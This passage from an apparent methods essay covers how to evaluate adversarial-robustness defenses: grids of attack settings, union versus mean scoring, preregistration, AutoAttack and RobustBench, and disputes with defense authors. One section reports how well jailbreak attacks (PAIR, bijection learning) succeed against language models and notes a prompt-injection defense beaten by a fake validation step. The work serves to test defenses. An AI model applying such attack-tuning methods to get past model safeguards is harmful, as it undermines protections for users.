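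*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. One group had reported that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces more accurate networks than Adam, a popular alternative. Two other groups found that the advantage disappeared once they tuned a setting of Adam that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues compared the two optimizers on CIFAR-10 at 96 combinations of that setting and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. SGD won over a middle range of learning rates, and Adam tended to win on either side of it. The learning rate, not the neglected setting, explained almost all of the variation.

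A learning rate can take any value, so nobody can try them all. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results they had, then tried the combinations of settings where the model was least certain. They argue for exploring this way, rather than searching for the best result, when the aim is to learn how general a claim is. Somebody testing a defense, however, aims to find the most damaging setting. A smooth model of average accuracy could miss a narrow range of settings where the attack works, and it wouldn't show which images the attack succeeds on at each setting.

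### A multiverse of attacks

To build a multiverse for PGD, an evaluator would list the choices, list the options for each, and run every combination on the same images. If choice $j$ has $k_j$ options, the number of combinations is

$$K=\prod_j k_j$$

Four loss functions, three step sizes, three ways of computing the gradient, targeted or untargeted attacks, and steps with or without momentum make 144 combinations. Adding a choice with three options raises the total to 432. With 100 steps and 10 restarts each, the 144 combinations need 144,000 gradient computations per image.

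Some settings don't need a place in the grid. A 1,000-step run includes the results of a 100-step run, so an evaluator who records every success doesn't need to run the shorter one separately, unless the attack's step sizes depend on the total number of steps. Likewise, a run with many restarts includes the results of a run with fewer. The limit on perturbation size doesn't belong in the grid either. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require every analysis in a multiverse to estimate the same quantity, or at least a comparable one, and accuracy under a limit of 4 brightness levels is a different quantity from accuracy under a limit of 8.

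Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built a grid much like this one. They split up well-known attacks and recombined the components: four losses, three rules for weighting the input features, three norms for shaping each step, four optimizers, and two options that can each be on or off. That gives 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran the attacks on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware, against both undefended and adversarially trained models.

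To judge each attack they drew the lower envelope of all the accuracy curves. At each budget $b$, this is the lowest accuracy that any one attack $A$ achieves:

$$E(b)=\min_{A}\ \mathrm{acc}_A(b)$$

The budget is the size of the change to the input, sometimes plus a penalty for computing time. The envelope uses the single most effective attack at each budget, rather than the most effective attack on each input, so it can still overstate robustness.

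No single attack was the strongest at every budget. On MNIST, the best new combination brought accuracy below 1% with half the $\ell_2$ perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which more defense papers use, the best new combination improved on the best known attack by only 8%.

Trying the whole grid on an undefended model and then running only the best few settings on the defense saves effort, but it can select weak attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues found that the ten best $\ell_2$ attacks on the undefended MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one, so ten attacks picked at random would probably have done better. The researchers chose this as a striking case, and rankings carried over better on some other datasets, but an evaluator facing a new defense doesn't know in advance which case applies.

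### Two measures for language models

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want papers on jailbreaks to report results for every setting tested, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure gives the gap between the best setting and the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

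where ASR is the attack success rate. It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded:

$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of settings, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ is the set of requests on which setting $v$ succeeded, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all requests tested. This is the worst case per input, counted in successful attacks.

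They tested two published attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests from HarmBench. For the small open-weight model Mistral-7B the results were:

| Attack | Settings | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |

PAIR's nine settings combine three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The 88% covers only the three templates at three rounds. With either attack, an evaluator who reported only the best setting would have missed 19 requests that another setting broke. The gap was larger against Llama 3.1 8B, a more resistant model, where the best setting of bijection learning succeeded on 17% of requests and all 36 settings together succeeded on 43%.

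These unions may partly reflect the number of attempts instead of the variety of settings. Maple and colleagues did not compare three different templates with three runs of the best one. If the successes of the three templates had been statistically independent, the union would have been

$$1-(0.47)(0.45)(0.31)\approx 93\%$$

The measured 88% is a little lower, so the templates overlap somewhat more than independent attacks would. They break different requests, but repeated runs of one template might have done so too.

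The judge is another source of uncertainty. A trained classifier decided whether each reply was harmful, and its false alarms would add up over 36 attempts. People would need to read the replies counted in the 100% figure before anyone relied on it.

### The mean or the union?

A psychologist runs a multiverse analysis to find out how typical a result is. If only 7 of 120 analyses give a significant result, the other 113 count against the finding. An attacker needs only one setting that works, so if 1 of 144 settings breaks an image, the defense fails on that image even though the other 143 settings didn't break it.

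Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two ways to read a multiverse. In the probabilistic reading, results that turn up more often are more likely to be correct. In the possibilistic reading, any result that turns up even once remains possible. They warn that the probabilistic reading can mislead, because the analyses are neither equally plausible nor independent. They also say that researchers usually find the possibilistic reading unattractive, since it seldom supports a firm conclusion. It does support one for attacks on image classifiers, because a single successful attack is enough to show that the classifier can be fooled on that image.

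The mean also depends on which settings the evaluator puts in the grid. Suppose one setting succeeds on 80% of inputs. Alone, it has a mean of 80% and a sensitivity of 0. Add four settings that never succeed, and the mean falls to 16% while the sensitivity rises to

$$\frac{80-16}{80}=0.8$$

The union is 80% in both cases. With $m$ useless settings and one that works, the sensitivity is always $m/(m+1)$, whether the working setting breaks 80% of inputs or 8%. As with averages over several attacks, a defense author could make the defense look better by adding useless settings to the grid.

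Something similar happens in the Mistral results without any padding. PAIR's mean includes one-round versions, though a serious attacker would have no reason to stop after one round. Counting only the three-round versions raises the mean from 39.7% to 59% and lowers the sensitivity from 0.425 to 0.14.

Bijection learning is a harder case because its best setting, at 81%, switches off the transformation that the attack is named after, as do five others. These six settings have a mean of 65.7%, a sensitivity of 0.19 and a union of 95%. The other 30 have a mean of 6% and a sensitivity of 0.79, and their best setting reaches 28%. Researchers could reasonably exclude the six when measuring how well bijection learning works, because those settings hardly test it, but should keep them when measuring how safe Mistral-7B is.

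Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) describe the same problem in psychology in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. Five decisions with two options each multiply the number of analyses by 32. If one option is clearly better in each decision, only 3% of those analyses are justified, so an average over all of them means very little.

Maple and colleagues want to keep the best result, but they also defend the mean as a way to compare attacks. An attack that reaches 80% with one lucky setting differs from one that reaches 50% with almost any setting. The difference matters to an attacker who gets a single attempt and can't find out beforehand which setting works. But for this purpose the mean has to weight each setting by the chance that the attacker would pick it, and equal weights over a grid are unlikely to match those chances. Authors who claim that a defense resists every attack within a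 threat model should report the union.

Results for individual settings are still useful for diagnosis because they show changes that a single summary figure would hide. If accuracy falls by 20 points when the steps get larger, as it did for Ensemble Diversity, the attack was too weak and the author should keep tuning it.

### Who decides which settings are reasonable?

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which analyses to include, and hope their method will make the disagreement easier to see. The method doesn't always resolve the disagreement. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups who applied it to the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being is small. The other disputed some of the first group's choices, looked at girls and social media, and found a substantial harmful association.

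A union leaves less to argue about because an ineffective setting wastes computation but can't cancel the successes of other settings, so a critic has no reason to demand its removal. The three criteria for a reasonable analysis also become easier to apply. The attack must stay within the threat model, its code must work as intended, and it shouldn't repeat a run already in the grid.

Faulty code, however, distorts a union more than it distorts a mean. If one of 144 settings exceeded the perturbation limit, as the attack on the multi-resolution ensemble did, and broke every image, it would raise the union to 100% but raise the mean by less than one percentage point. Evaluators therefore need to check the size of the change in every image they count as broken.

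A defense author can still leave out a good attack, and has an interest in doing so. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, lists three ways to find the options: review the literature, consult a panel of experts, or ask independent teams for one analysis each. A literature review would have worked badly for graph defenses, because most researchers prepared their attacks on an undefended network and the review would have returned many versions of the same weak test. Independent teams are more promising, because one team with a good idea is enough to change the union of attacks.

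### What a full grid costs

Maple and colleagues argue that fuller reporting takes little extra work, because authors who publish their best setting have usually tried others to find it. They ask only for results on settings that authors have already run. Many papers already give a success rate for several settings, but not which requests each one broke, so readers can't count the requests that at least one setting broke. Publishing those lists would take almost no extra work. It would also let the next researcher add a new attack to the old results without rerunning the earlier attacks.

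Running a full grid can take a lot of compute, but the union takes less than the mean. Once a setting breaks an image, that image counts toward the union, and the evaluator can leave it out of all later runs. If the first of 144 settings breaks 80% of the images, the other 143 need to run on only the remaining 20%, and the whole grid takes about a fifth of the compute. To calculate the mean, the evaluator has to run every setting on every image. The saving is smallest when the defense appears strong, since few images drop out.

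Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of the analyses when there are too many to run them all, and Short and colleagues list software for drawing the sample. A random sample is good for estimating the typical result but poor for finding a rare success. If only one of 144 settings breaks the defense, a random sample of 20 will include it only 14% of the time. An evaluator with limited computation would do better to start with a few very different attacks and then vary whichever comes closest to breaking the defense.

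### Attacks that are not in the grid

A grid of any size contains only combinations of parts that somebody has already thought of. An evaluator in 2017 could have crossed every published loss with every step size and optimizer and still not have tried treating a cleaning step as the identity function when computing the gradient, a technique Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. Against a defense that gives no useful gradient, hundreds of settings could then have failed for the same reason, and a reader might mistake one piece of evidence for hundreds.

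Sheatsley and colleagues criticize AutoAttack because its fixed set of attacks may fail where an expert could design one that works. The same criticism applies to their own 576 attacks. They note that their scheme allows a substitute gradient, but they used only the ordinary one, and they tested only adversarial training, a defense that doesn't usually require a substitute.

Language-model attacks are even harder to lay out in a grid, because their most important component is often the content of the text. An evaluator could vary the number of attempts, the base model and the position of AgentDojo's fixed template and never try the fake "validation" step that beat Prompt Sandwiching.

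A grid is more useful once someone has designed an adaptive attack, because even a well-designed attack can fail with poor settings. For example, an evaluator who attacks k-Winners Take All by averaging the gradient over random points still has to find out how many points are enough.

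## Can a defense evaluation be preregistered?

An author who runs a large grid of attacks still sees the results before deciding when to stop and what to report. Psychologists restrict this freedom by preregistering their studies. Before they know their results, they deposit a dated plan with an independent registry. The plan states the hypothesis, the number of participants, the rules for excluding data and the analysis. They may depart from it later if they disclose the change. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan before the study begins, and a journal that accepts it agrees to publish the results whether or not they support the hypothesis.

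### The record in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly sampled ordinary psychology articles, and found positive results in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. They think registered reports plausibly reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats, and psychologists may choose registered reports for the ideas they are least sure of.

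Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a prototype of registered reports in parapsychology, long before mainstream psychologists adopted the format. There too, the registered reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

Evidence for registration without advance review is more mixed. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies that looked for links between brain measurements and psychological traits. Of the 26 that mentioned a preregistration, 81% reported at least one significant effect, compared with 97% of the others. This gap is much smaller than for registered reports, and 26 studies is a small sample.

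Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the articles that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They found 38 plans but dropped 11 because they could not tell which document was the final plan or it lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every change, and 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose. Some changes were trivial, such as one team's disclosed change from testing 80 children to testing 81. But 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data, and 13 to the statistical analysis. In a defense paper, the equivalents would be changing which images count and how to combine the attacks.

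In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) checked 300 studies and found that plans still often lacked detail and that undisclosed changes were common. Researchers who filled in longer, more specific forms usually wrote better plans, which is a reason to design a form specifically for defenses.

### The debate in machine learning

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made the case for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language. They found only four papers in its main archive that mentioned preregistration. They recommend it for making researchers' expectations explicit, and registered reports for giving negative results the same chance of publication as positive ones. They accept that a plan may have gaps, and that a dishonest researcher could register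 several plans or register a study that is already finished.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue between a supporter and a skeptic. The skeptic points out that researchers can run experiments first and register only what worked. Researchers who have publicly predicted a result may also try harder to defend it. The paper concludes that reviewers should require registration only where mistakes could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications, because elsewhere other researchers quickly replicate work and correct errors. That reason is weak for defenses, because few researchers re-evaluate old ones.

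Another of the skeptic's arguments works the other way round for defenses. One working implementation can show that a technique helps, but showing that it doesn't help requires ruling out every implementation. Negative results are therefore hard to establish, and the skeptic doubts that registration would make them any easier. The positive claim for a defense is that no allowed attack succeeds, so a single successful attack refutes it. A registered report on a failed defense would therefore have a firm conclusion to publish.

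*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage form. Before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. After choosing a final model, but before testing it, they record its settings, any changes to the plan and whether they have already seen the test data. An earlier study of social media posts illustrates why researchers should choose the measure first. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts are, while one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first and present it as a success.

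Hofman and colleagues tried the form in 90-minute sessions with six PhD students, who used it while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student decided during training that another way to fill in missing answers was better but kept to the registered one. Several would probably have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one without a reminder to commit to one. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data, which the form is supposed to prevent.

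### What became of the preregistered papers

Machine-learning conferences have tried registered reports on a small scale. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the experiment began in computer vision in 2019 and moved to NeurIPS in 2020. The 2020 proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 full papers. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* reports that reviewers accepted ten proposals for the 2021 workshop and that authors had until May 2022 to submit their results. dblp's record of the proceedings, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists only three results papers. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after poor results. If poor results deterred them, the format did not remove publication bias, because authors could still withhold papers that reviewers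 had promised to accept.

Two of the 23 papers from 2020 concerned adversarial robustness. One examined whether robust models treat some classes of image worse than others. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2020) tested whether three features of the cerebellum, a brain region involved in learning movements, make networks more robust: a very wide layer of cells, sparse connections between cells, and a gradual weakening of some connections.

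The plan specified MNIST with $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.1 and 0.3, and CIFAR-10 with limits of 2 and 8 brightness levels. PGD would start with 40 steps of size 0.01, but Liu and colleagues reserved the right to change these settings so that gradient masking would not mislead them. This flexibility was sensible, since a step of 0.01 exceeds the smaller CIFAR-10 limit of about 0.008. They also promised to compare PGD with a one-step attack, double the number of steps to check that the success rate had stopped rising, and run the attack with no limit on perturbation size.

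None of the three features improved robustness significantly, but the paper appeared anyway. Liu and colleagues had expected an improvement but argued in advance that a negative result would interest neuroscientists, who could then look for adversarial examples in real brains. Most defense authors don't have a second audience like this. Liu and colleagues also tested wider networks than planned, with up to 200,000 cells in the wide layer instead of 50,000. Readers can see this change because the paper prints the plan alongside the results.

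As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a registered evaluation of a newly proposed defense.

### Why a plan should not fix the attack

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018, illustrates the danger of naming an exact attack in advance. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoded values jump from one level to the next, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The defense's inventors therefore designed an attack for the encoding and trained a model against it. That model kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, considerably lower than with adversarial training alone.

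If the inventors had registered their attack and all its settings beforehand, they would have followed the plan and reported 80%, with a dated document to support a figure that was 50 points too high. The plan would have been honest, and the attack was even designed for their defense.

In the inventors' own tests, adversarial images prepared on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than their attack with full access to the model did. This was a warning that their attack was too weak, because attackers with full access should do at least as well as attackers without it. A plan that required the inventors to keep working on their attack whenever it did worse than one without full access would have been more useful than a plan that named the attack.

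Registering an attack once the defense is final doesn't solve the problem, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector that switches off parts of the network only after studying why their first tailored attack had done badly. If they had registered that first attack and kept to it, they would have had to report that the detector mostly worked.

Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. This comparison is sound for the defense, because an author who changes the defense after seeing how it was attacked has a new defense, which needs a new adaptive attack. It is not sound for the attack, because repeatedly adjusting an attack brings the worst-case score closer to the truth, whereas repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its test score makes that score too high. A registration should therefore freeze the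 defense but let the author keep improving the attack.

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have faced a milder form of this difficulty. Bell and Kampman suggest that researchers who can't predict the best settings for a model could register how they will search for them. For a defense, the registered procedure would include the minimum the authors must try, when they may stop, and a requirement to report everything they tried.

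### A sample registration

Suppose a team is developing ClearPass, an imaginary filter that cleans each CIFAR-10 image before an adversarially trained classifier sees it. The team could complete a form like this on two dates, following Hofman and colleagues:

| Item | Entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Robust accuracy of at least 55%, and at least 3 points higher than the same classifier without the filter | Before training |
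| Threat model | The attacker wants any wrong answer and knows everything except future random draws | Before training |
| Perturbation size | $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 brightness levels for the claim, plus a curve from 0 to 32 | Before training |
| Test images | 1,000 images, chosen using a public lottery draw held after the defense is final. Images misclassified without an attack count as failures | Before training |
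| Scoring | Worst case per input over all runs, after checking the size of every change | Before training |
| Defense | Final code and weights, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change | Before the final attacks |
| Minimum effort | PGD and APGD with 1,000 steps and 20 restarts, an attack prepared on another model, an attack that only sends queries, three different attacks designed for the filter, and a pass on the binarization test | Before the final attacks |
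| Stopping rule | Stop only if doubling the steps and restarts breaks fewer than 5 more images, the last three new ideas together break fewer than 5 more, and attacks without access to the model break nothing that the others missed | Before the final attacks |
| Reporting | Code, settings, dates and broken images for every attack on the final defense, including attacks abandoned as faulty | Before the final attacks |

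The claim follows the advice of Athalye and colleagues to be specific and testable. If accuracy falls to 54%, the team has to report that the claim failed. The minimum effort applies only to the team and doesn't limit attackers in the threat model, so an outsider who breaks ClearPass with 10,000 steps still refutes the claim.

### Choices the form closes

The team can't switch norms after a poor result, report only a favorable perturbation size, or leave out images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. Because the lottery happens after the defense is final, the team can't try several samples of images and keep the easiest. The scoring rule prevents the team from averaging a strong attack with several useless ones. If the team follows the reporting rule, it also can't drop an attack that succeeded.

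The stopping rule would have made a large difference to the evaluations of some published defenses. Ensemble Diversity stopped at 48% accuracy after ten small steps. Each change that Tramèr and colleagues later made to the attack lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points, or 20 images in 1,000. Under a limit of 5 images, the evaluation would have had to continue at every stage until no robust images were left. The images prepared on another model would have prevented Thermometer Encoding from stopping at 80%. But the rule would not have required a smooth approximation, and the researchers might have gone on attacking for months without thinking of it.

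For a language model, the team would also have to list on the form the base model and its version, the harmful goals, the number of attempts and conversation turns, and how it will count empty replies. It would have to specify the judge and the number of votes needed for a success, because a different voting rule changed which Claude model looked weakest in Franco's tests. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest registering the human evaluation of a model's output, and a defense team could also register how people will check the judge's decisions. Freezing the defense is harder if it runs on a company's model, because the company may change the model during the test.

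### Choices it leaves open

The team still decides which adaptive attacks to design, how long to work on each, and when to abandon it. Requiring "three different attacks" is a weak safeguard because nobody can define in advance how different they must be. The team could change one attack's loss function twice and count the versions as three attacks. It could also design three attacks in good faith that all aim at the wrong target, as the single attack in the original evaluation of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training did.

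Even three serious ideas may be too few. Suppose ClearPass is weak, and each new idea has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing the weakness. The chance that three ideas in a row fail is

$$(1-0.2)^3\approx 51\%$$

The team would need 14 failed ideas to bring this below 5%. People who work together tend to overlook the same things, so their ideas are not independent and the true number would be higher. The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for a new defense. A reader who learns that three ideas failed knows how much the team tried, but can't use that to calculate the probability that the defense works.

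The comparison with the unfiltered classifier has a similar weakness. Standard attacks work well on adversarially trained models, so the unfiltered classifier's measured accuracy is probably close to its true value. The filter may make the same attacks less effective without making the model more robust. ClearPass's three-point gain could then come entirely from adversarial examples that the team failed to find.

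### How to follow the form and still mislead

The easiest way to mislead readers is to run the evaluation before registering it. The team could train 50 filters, run the likely attacks on all of them and keep the filter that best withstood them. It could then fill in the form, repeat the same attacks on the final defense and keep every promise it had made. The lottery would not prevent this, because the same attacks would also fail on new images. The form could include questions about how many filters the team trained and which attacks it ran during development, but readers would have to trust the answers.

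A team could also privately register plans for several defenses and publish only the plan for the one that withstood its attacks. Registries allow private plans so that researchers don't have to reveal their ideas early. If a registry automatically made every plan public after two years, readers could at least count the defenses that never led to a paper.

The duty to report every attack is also hard to enforce. One of the students in Hofman and colleagues' study proposed automatic, dated logs of each step of the work. Logs would reveal a failed experiment that a team forgot to report, but not a promising attack that it tried on another computer and never mentioned. An honest team can also omit a successful attack by mistake if it decides that the code must be faulty and stops investigating. The form therefore includes abandoned attacks and the images they broke, so that anyone with the model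 can run those images through it and check whether the team was right to dismiss the attacks.

A registered report would deal with some of this. Reviewers could reject three nearly identical attacks before the team ran them, or ask for a test the team had left out. They would have to review the attack plan after the defense was final, since they could not judge attacks on an unfinished filter. Researchers who broke their own defense after six months could still publish, which would remove one of the reasons Carlini gives for stopping early. But conferences already have too few expert reviewers for defense papers, and this format would require them to read each paper at least twice. The team would also still attack its own defense, and most researchers would rather publish a defense that works.

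## Should someone other than the author choose the attack?

A team that preregisters its evaluation still chooses the attacks on its own defense. It could instead run a fixed package of attacks, ask an independent expert to attack the defense, open it to a contest or hand it to an AI agent. Each option takes different choices away from the author, and the people who take over the attack have their own interests.

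### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense. It runs four attacks, always with the same settings:

| Attack | How it searches | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss | 100 steps, one run |
| Targeted APGD | Pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
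| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it.

The author doesn't have to choose a step size because APGD adjusts its own. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

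The targeted version of APGD also uses a loss that a model's confidence can't distort. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three largest logits, the untargeted form of this loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

With logits of 10, 6 and 2 and the first class correct, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes neither the model's decisions nor this loss, but it makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted version.

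Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers. For 48, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was a model whose authors had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models, averaging the gradient over 20 draws, and robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported for seven.

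Models with ordinary adversarial training usually lost only a few points of accuracy. The model of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of Hendrycks and colleagues from 57.4% to 54.92%. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain a little of these drops. But adversarial interpolation training fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, below the much older model of Mądry and colleagues.

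An author who runs AutoAttack unchanged no longer chooses the algorithms, losses, step sizes, number of steps or scoring rule, but still chooses the norm, the perturbation size and the test images. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, the authors chose to run AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes on 1,024 images. AutoAttack takes a modest amount of computation, about as much on average as the original evaluations did. Using a fixed program keeps the author's interest in the result from influencing the attack's design, but the program isn't adapted to the particular defense, so it may fail for reasons that a person might find by reading the paper.

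### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a leaderboard of the same name that removes some of the remaining choices. The organizers fix the perturbation size under the $\ell_\infty$ norm at 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. They also run AutoAttack themselves if a defense's authors share the model. Authors who don't share it can get a temporary entry, marked as unverified.

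RobustBench accepts only models on which AutoAttack is likely to work. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same answer every time, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying an image. These rules would exclude both thermometer encoding and DiffPure. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses breaking these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and that there is no standard test that works across them. The rules make the ranking more reliable, but they exclude the defenses that most need an outside test.

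The organizers invite anyone to submit a stronger attack and list the lowest accuracy found next to AutoAttack's result. They also flag an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. They added this warning after testing a k-Winners Take All model. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

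Because AutoAttack is public and never changes, an author can design a defense that these four attacks handle badly, or simply train many variants and keep the one with the highest score. RobustBench lists three models made by adding a component to another model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and its CIFAR-100 table has a fourth. The component is either MeanSparse, which simplifies a network's internal signals, or a block based on differential equations:

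| Added component | Accuracy without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equations, CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four additions seem to help under AutoAttack but to hurt once someone adapts the attack. The warning flag appeared for the model with differential equations but not for the models with MeanSparse.

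As of April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table had 98 defended models, none dated later than 2024, and the top model had 73.71% accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind. For 82 of the 98 models, the strongest known attack is AutoAttack itself. For another 12, the lowest accuracy comes from the defense's own paper and is at most 0.4 points below AutoAttack's figure. Either AutoAttack leaves little to find on models like these, or few outsiders have accepted the invitation to attack them.

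### Independent experts

Unlike AutoAttack, an expert can read the defense and design an attack for it. The author then controls almost nothing except the threat model, the code and weights that the expert receives, and, if the author commissions the test, the choice of expert.

That last choice is important because outsiders can test badly too. Croce and colleagues note that in a few cases the benchmark by Dong and colleagues gave higher robustness estimates than the original papers had. They also repeat Carlini's criticisms of another benchmark, DEEPSEC. It made defenses look too strong by averaging results over attacks, and too weak by using excessively large perturbations and testing defenses under threat models they weren't trained for.

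Experts are also scarce, and publication incentives can bias which defenses they attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, write that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so published attacks tend to break eight to thirteen at once. An expert who wants a publication therefore has a reason to pick defenses that look likely to fail and leave out any they can't break. This is the opposite of the author's incentive, and it would make the field look worse in published re-evaluations than it is. Outsiders do sometimes publish a failed attack, as Narisetty and colleagues did with Progent.

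An expert who benefits from breaking a defense may also go beyond the paper's threat model, by making slightly larger changes than it allows or assuming access it rules out. If the attacker releases the altered images, software can easily detect changes that are too large. It is harder to settle whether an attacker may submit the same image repeatedly or know a defense's random draws, unless the author specified this beforehand.

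Referees could name the attacks instead. A conference would ask authors to submit a finished model, and the referees would request particular tests before accepting the paper. A request could be as simple as "attack the original model and try those images on yours," which would have exposed the problem in the model with differential equations. But the authors would still run and tune the attack themselves, and an unpaid, anonymous referee gains little by thinking of a good one.

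Referees would also need more expertise than some have shown. Carlini describes a paper that IEEE S&P accepted in 2023, a year before Sabre. The earlier paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. The paper also claimed robustness against an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image. Referees who missed these problems would probably not have asked for a well-chosen adaptive attack.

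### The authors' right of reply

Attackers make mistakes, as with the attack on the multi-resolution ensemble, so a defense's authors should see an attack and have a chance to respond before it is published. This usually goes smoothly, as it did in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues.

Carlini describes a difficult dispute over Sabre. When asked how accuracy could be higher under attack than without one, the authors replied that their defense removes noise from the images. Carlini answered that an attack that returned every image unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks in their paper. The authors also said they had left a component out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and space was short. But Carlini's first attack had worked on the version without that component, so either the defense had already failed or the component was necessary and the paper should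 have described it.

When the authors said they had another fix, Carlini asked for it in six emails over six weeks, then appealed to the conference's program chairs, but still didn't get it. He went public in May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. The fix arrived three weeks later and changed about 300 lines of code, and Carlini broke that version too.

Giving defense authors a right to reply to an attack works better with a deadline and a fixed version of the defense. The authors could then show that the attack breaks the rules, contains an error or targets an incorrect copy of their model. They could also repair the defense, but the repaired version would count as a new defense, and the result against the original would stand. Without such a rule, authors can maintain a claim by changing the defense after every attack, and the attacker has to do more work each time.

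### Contests and bounties

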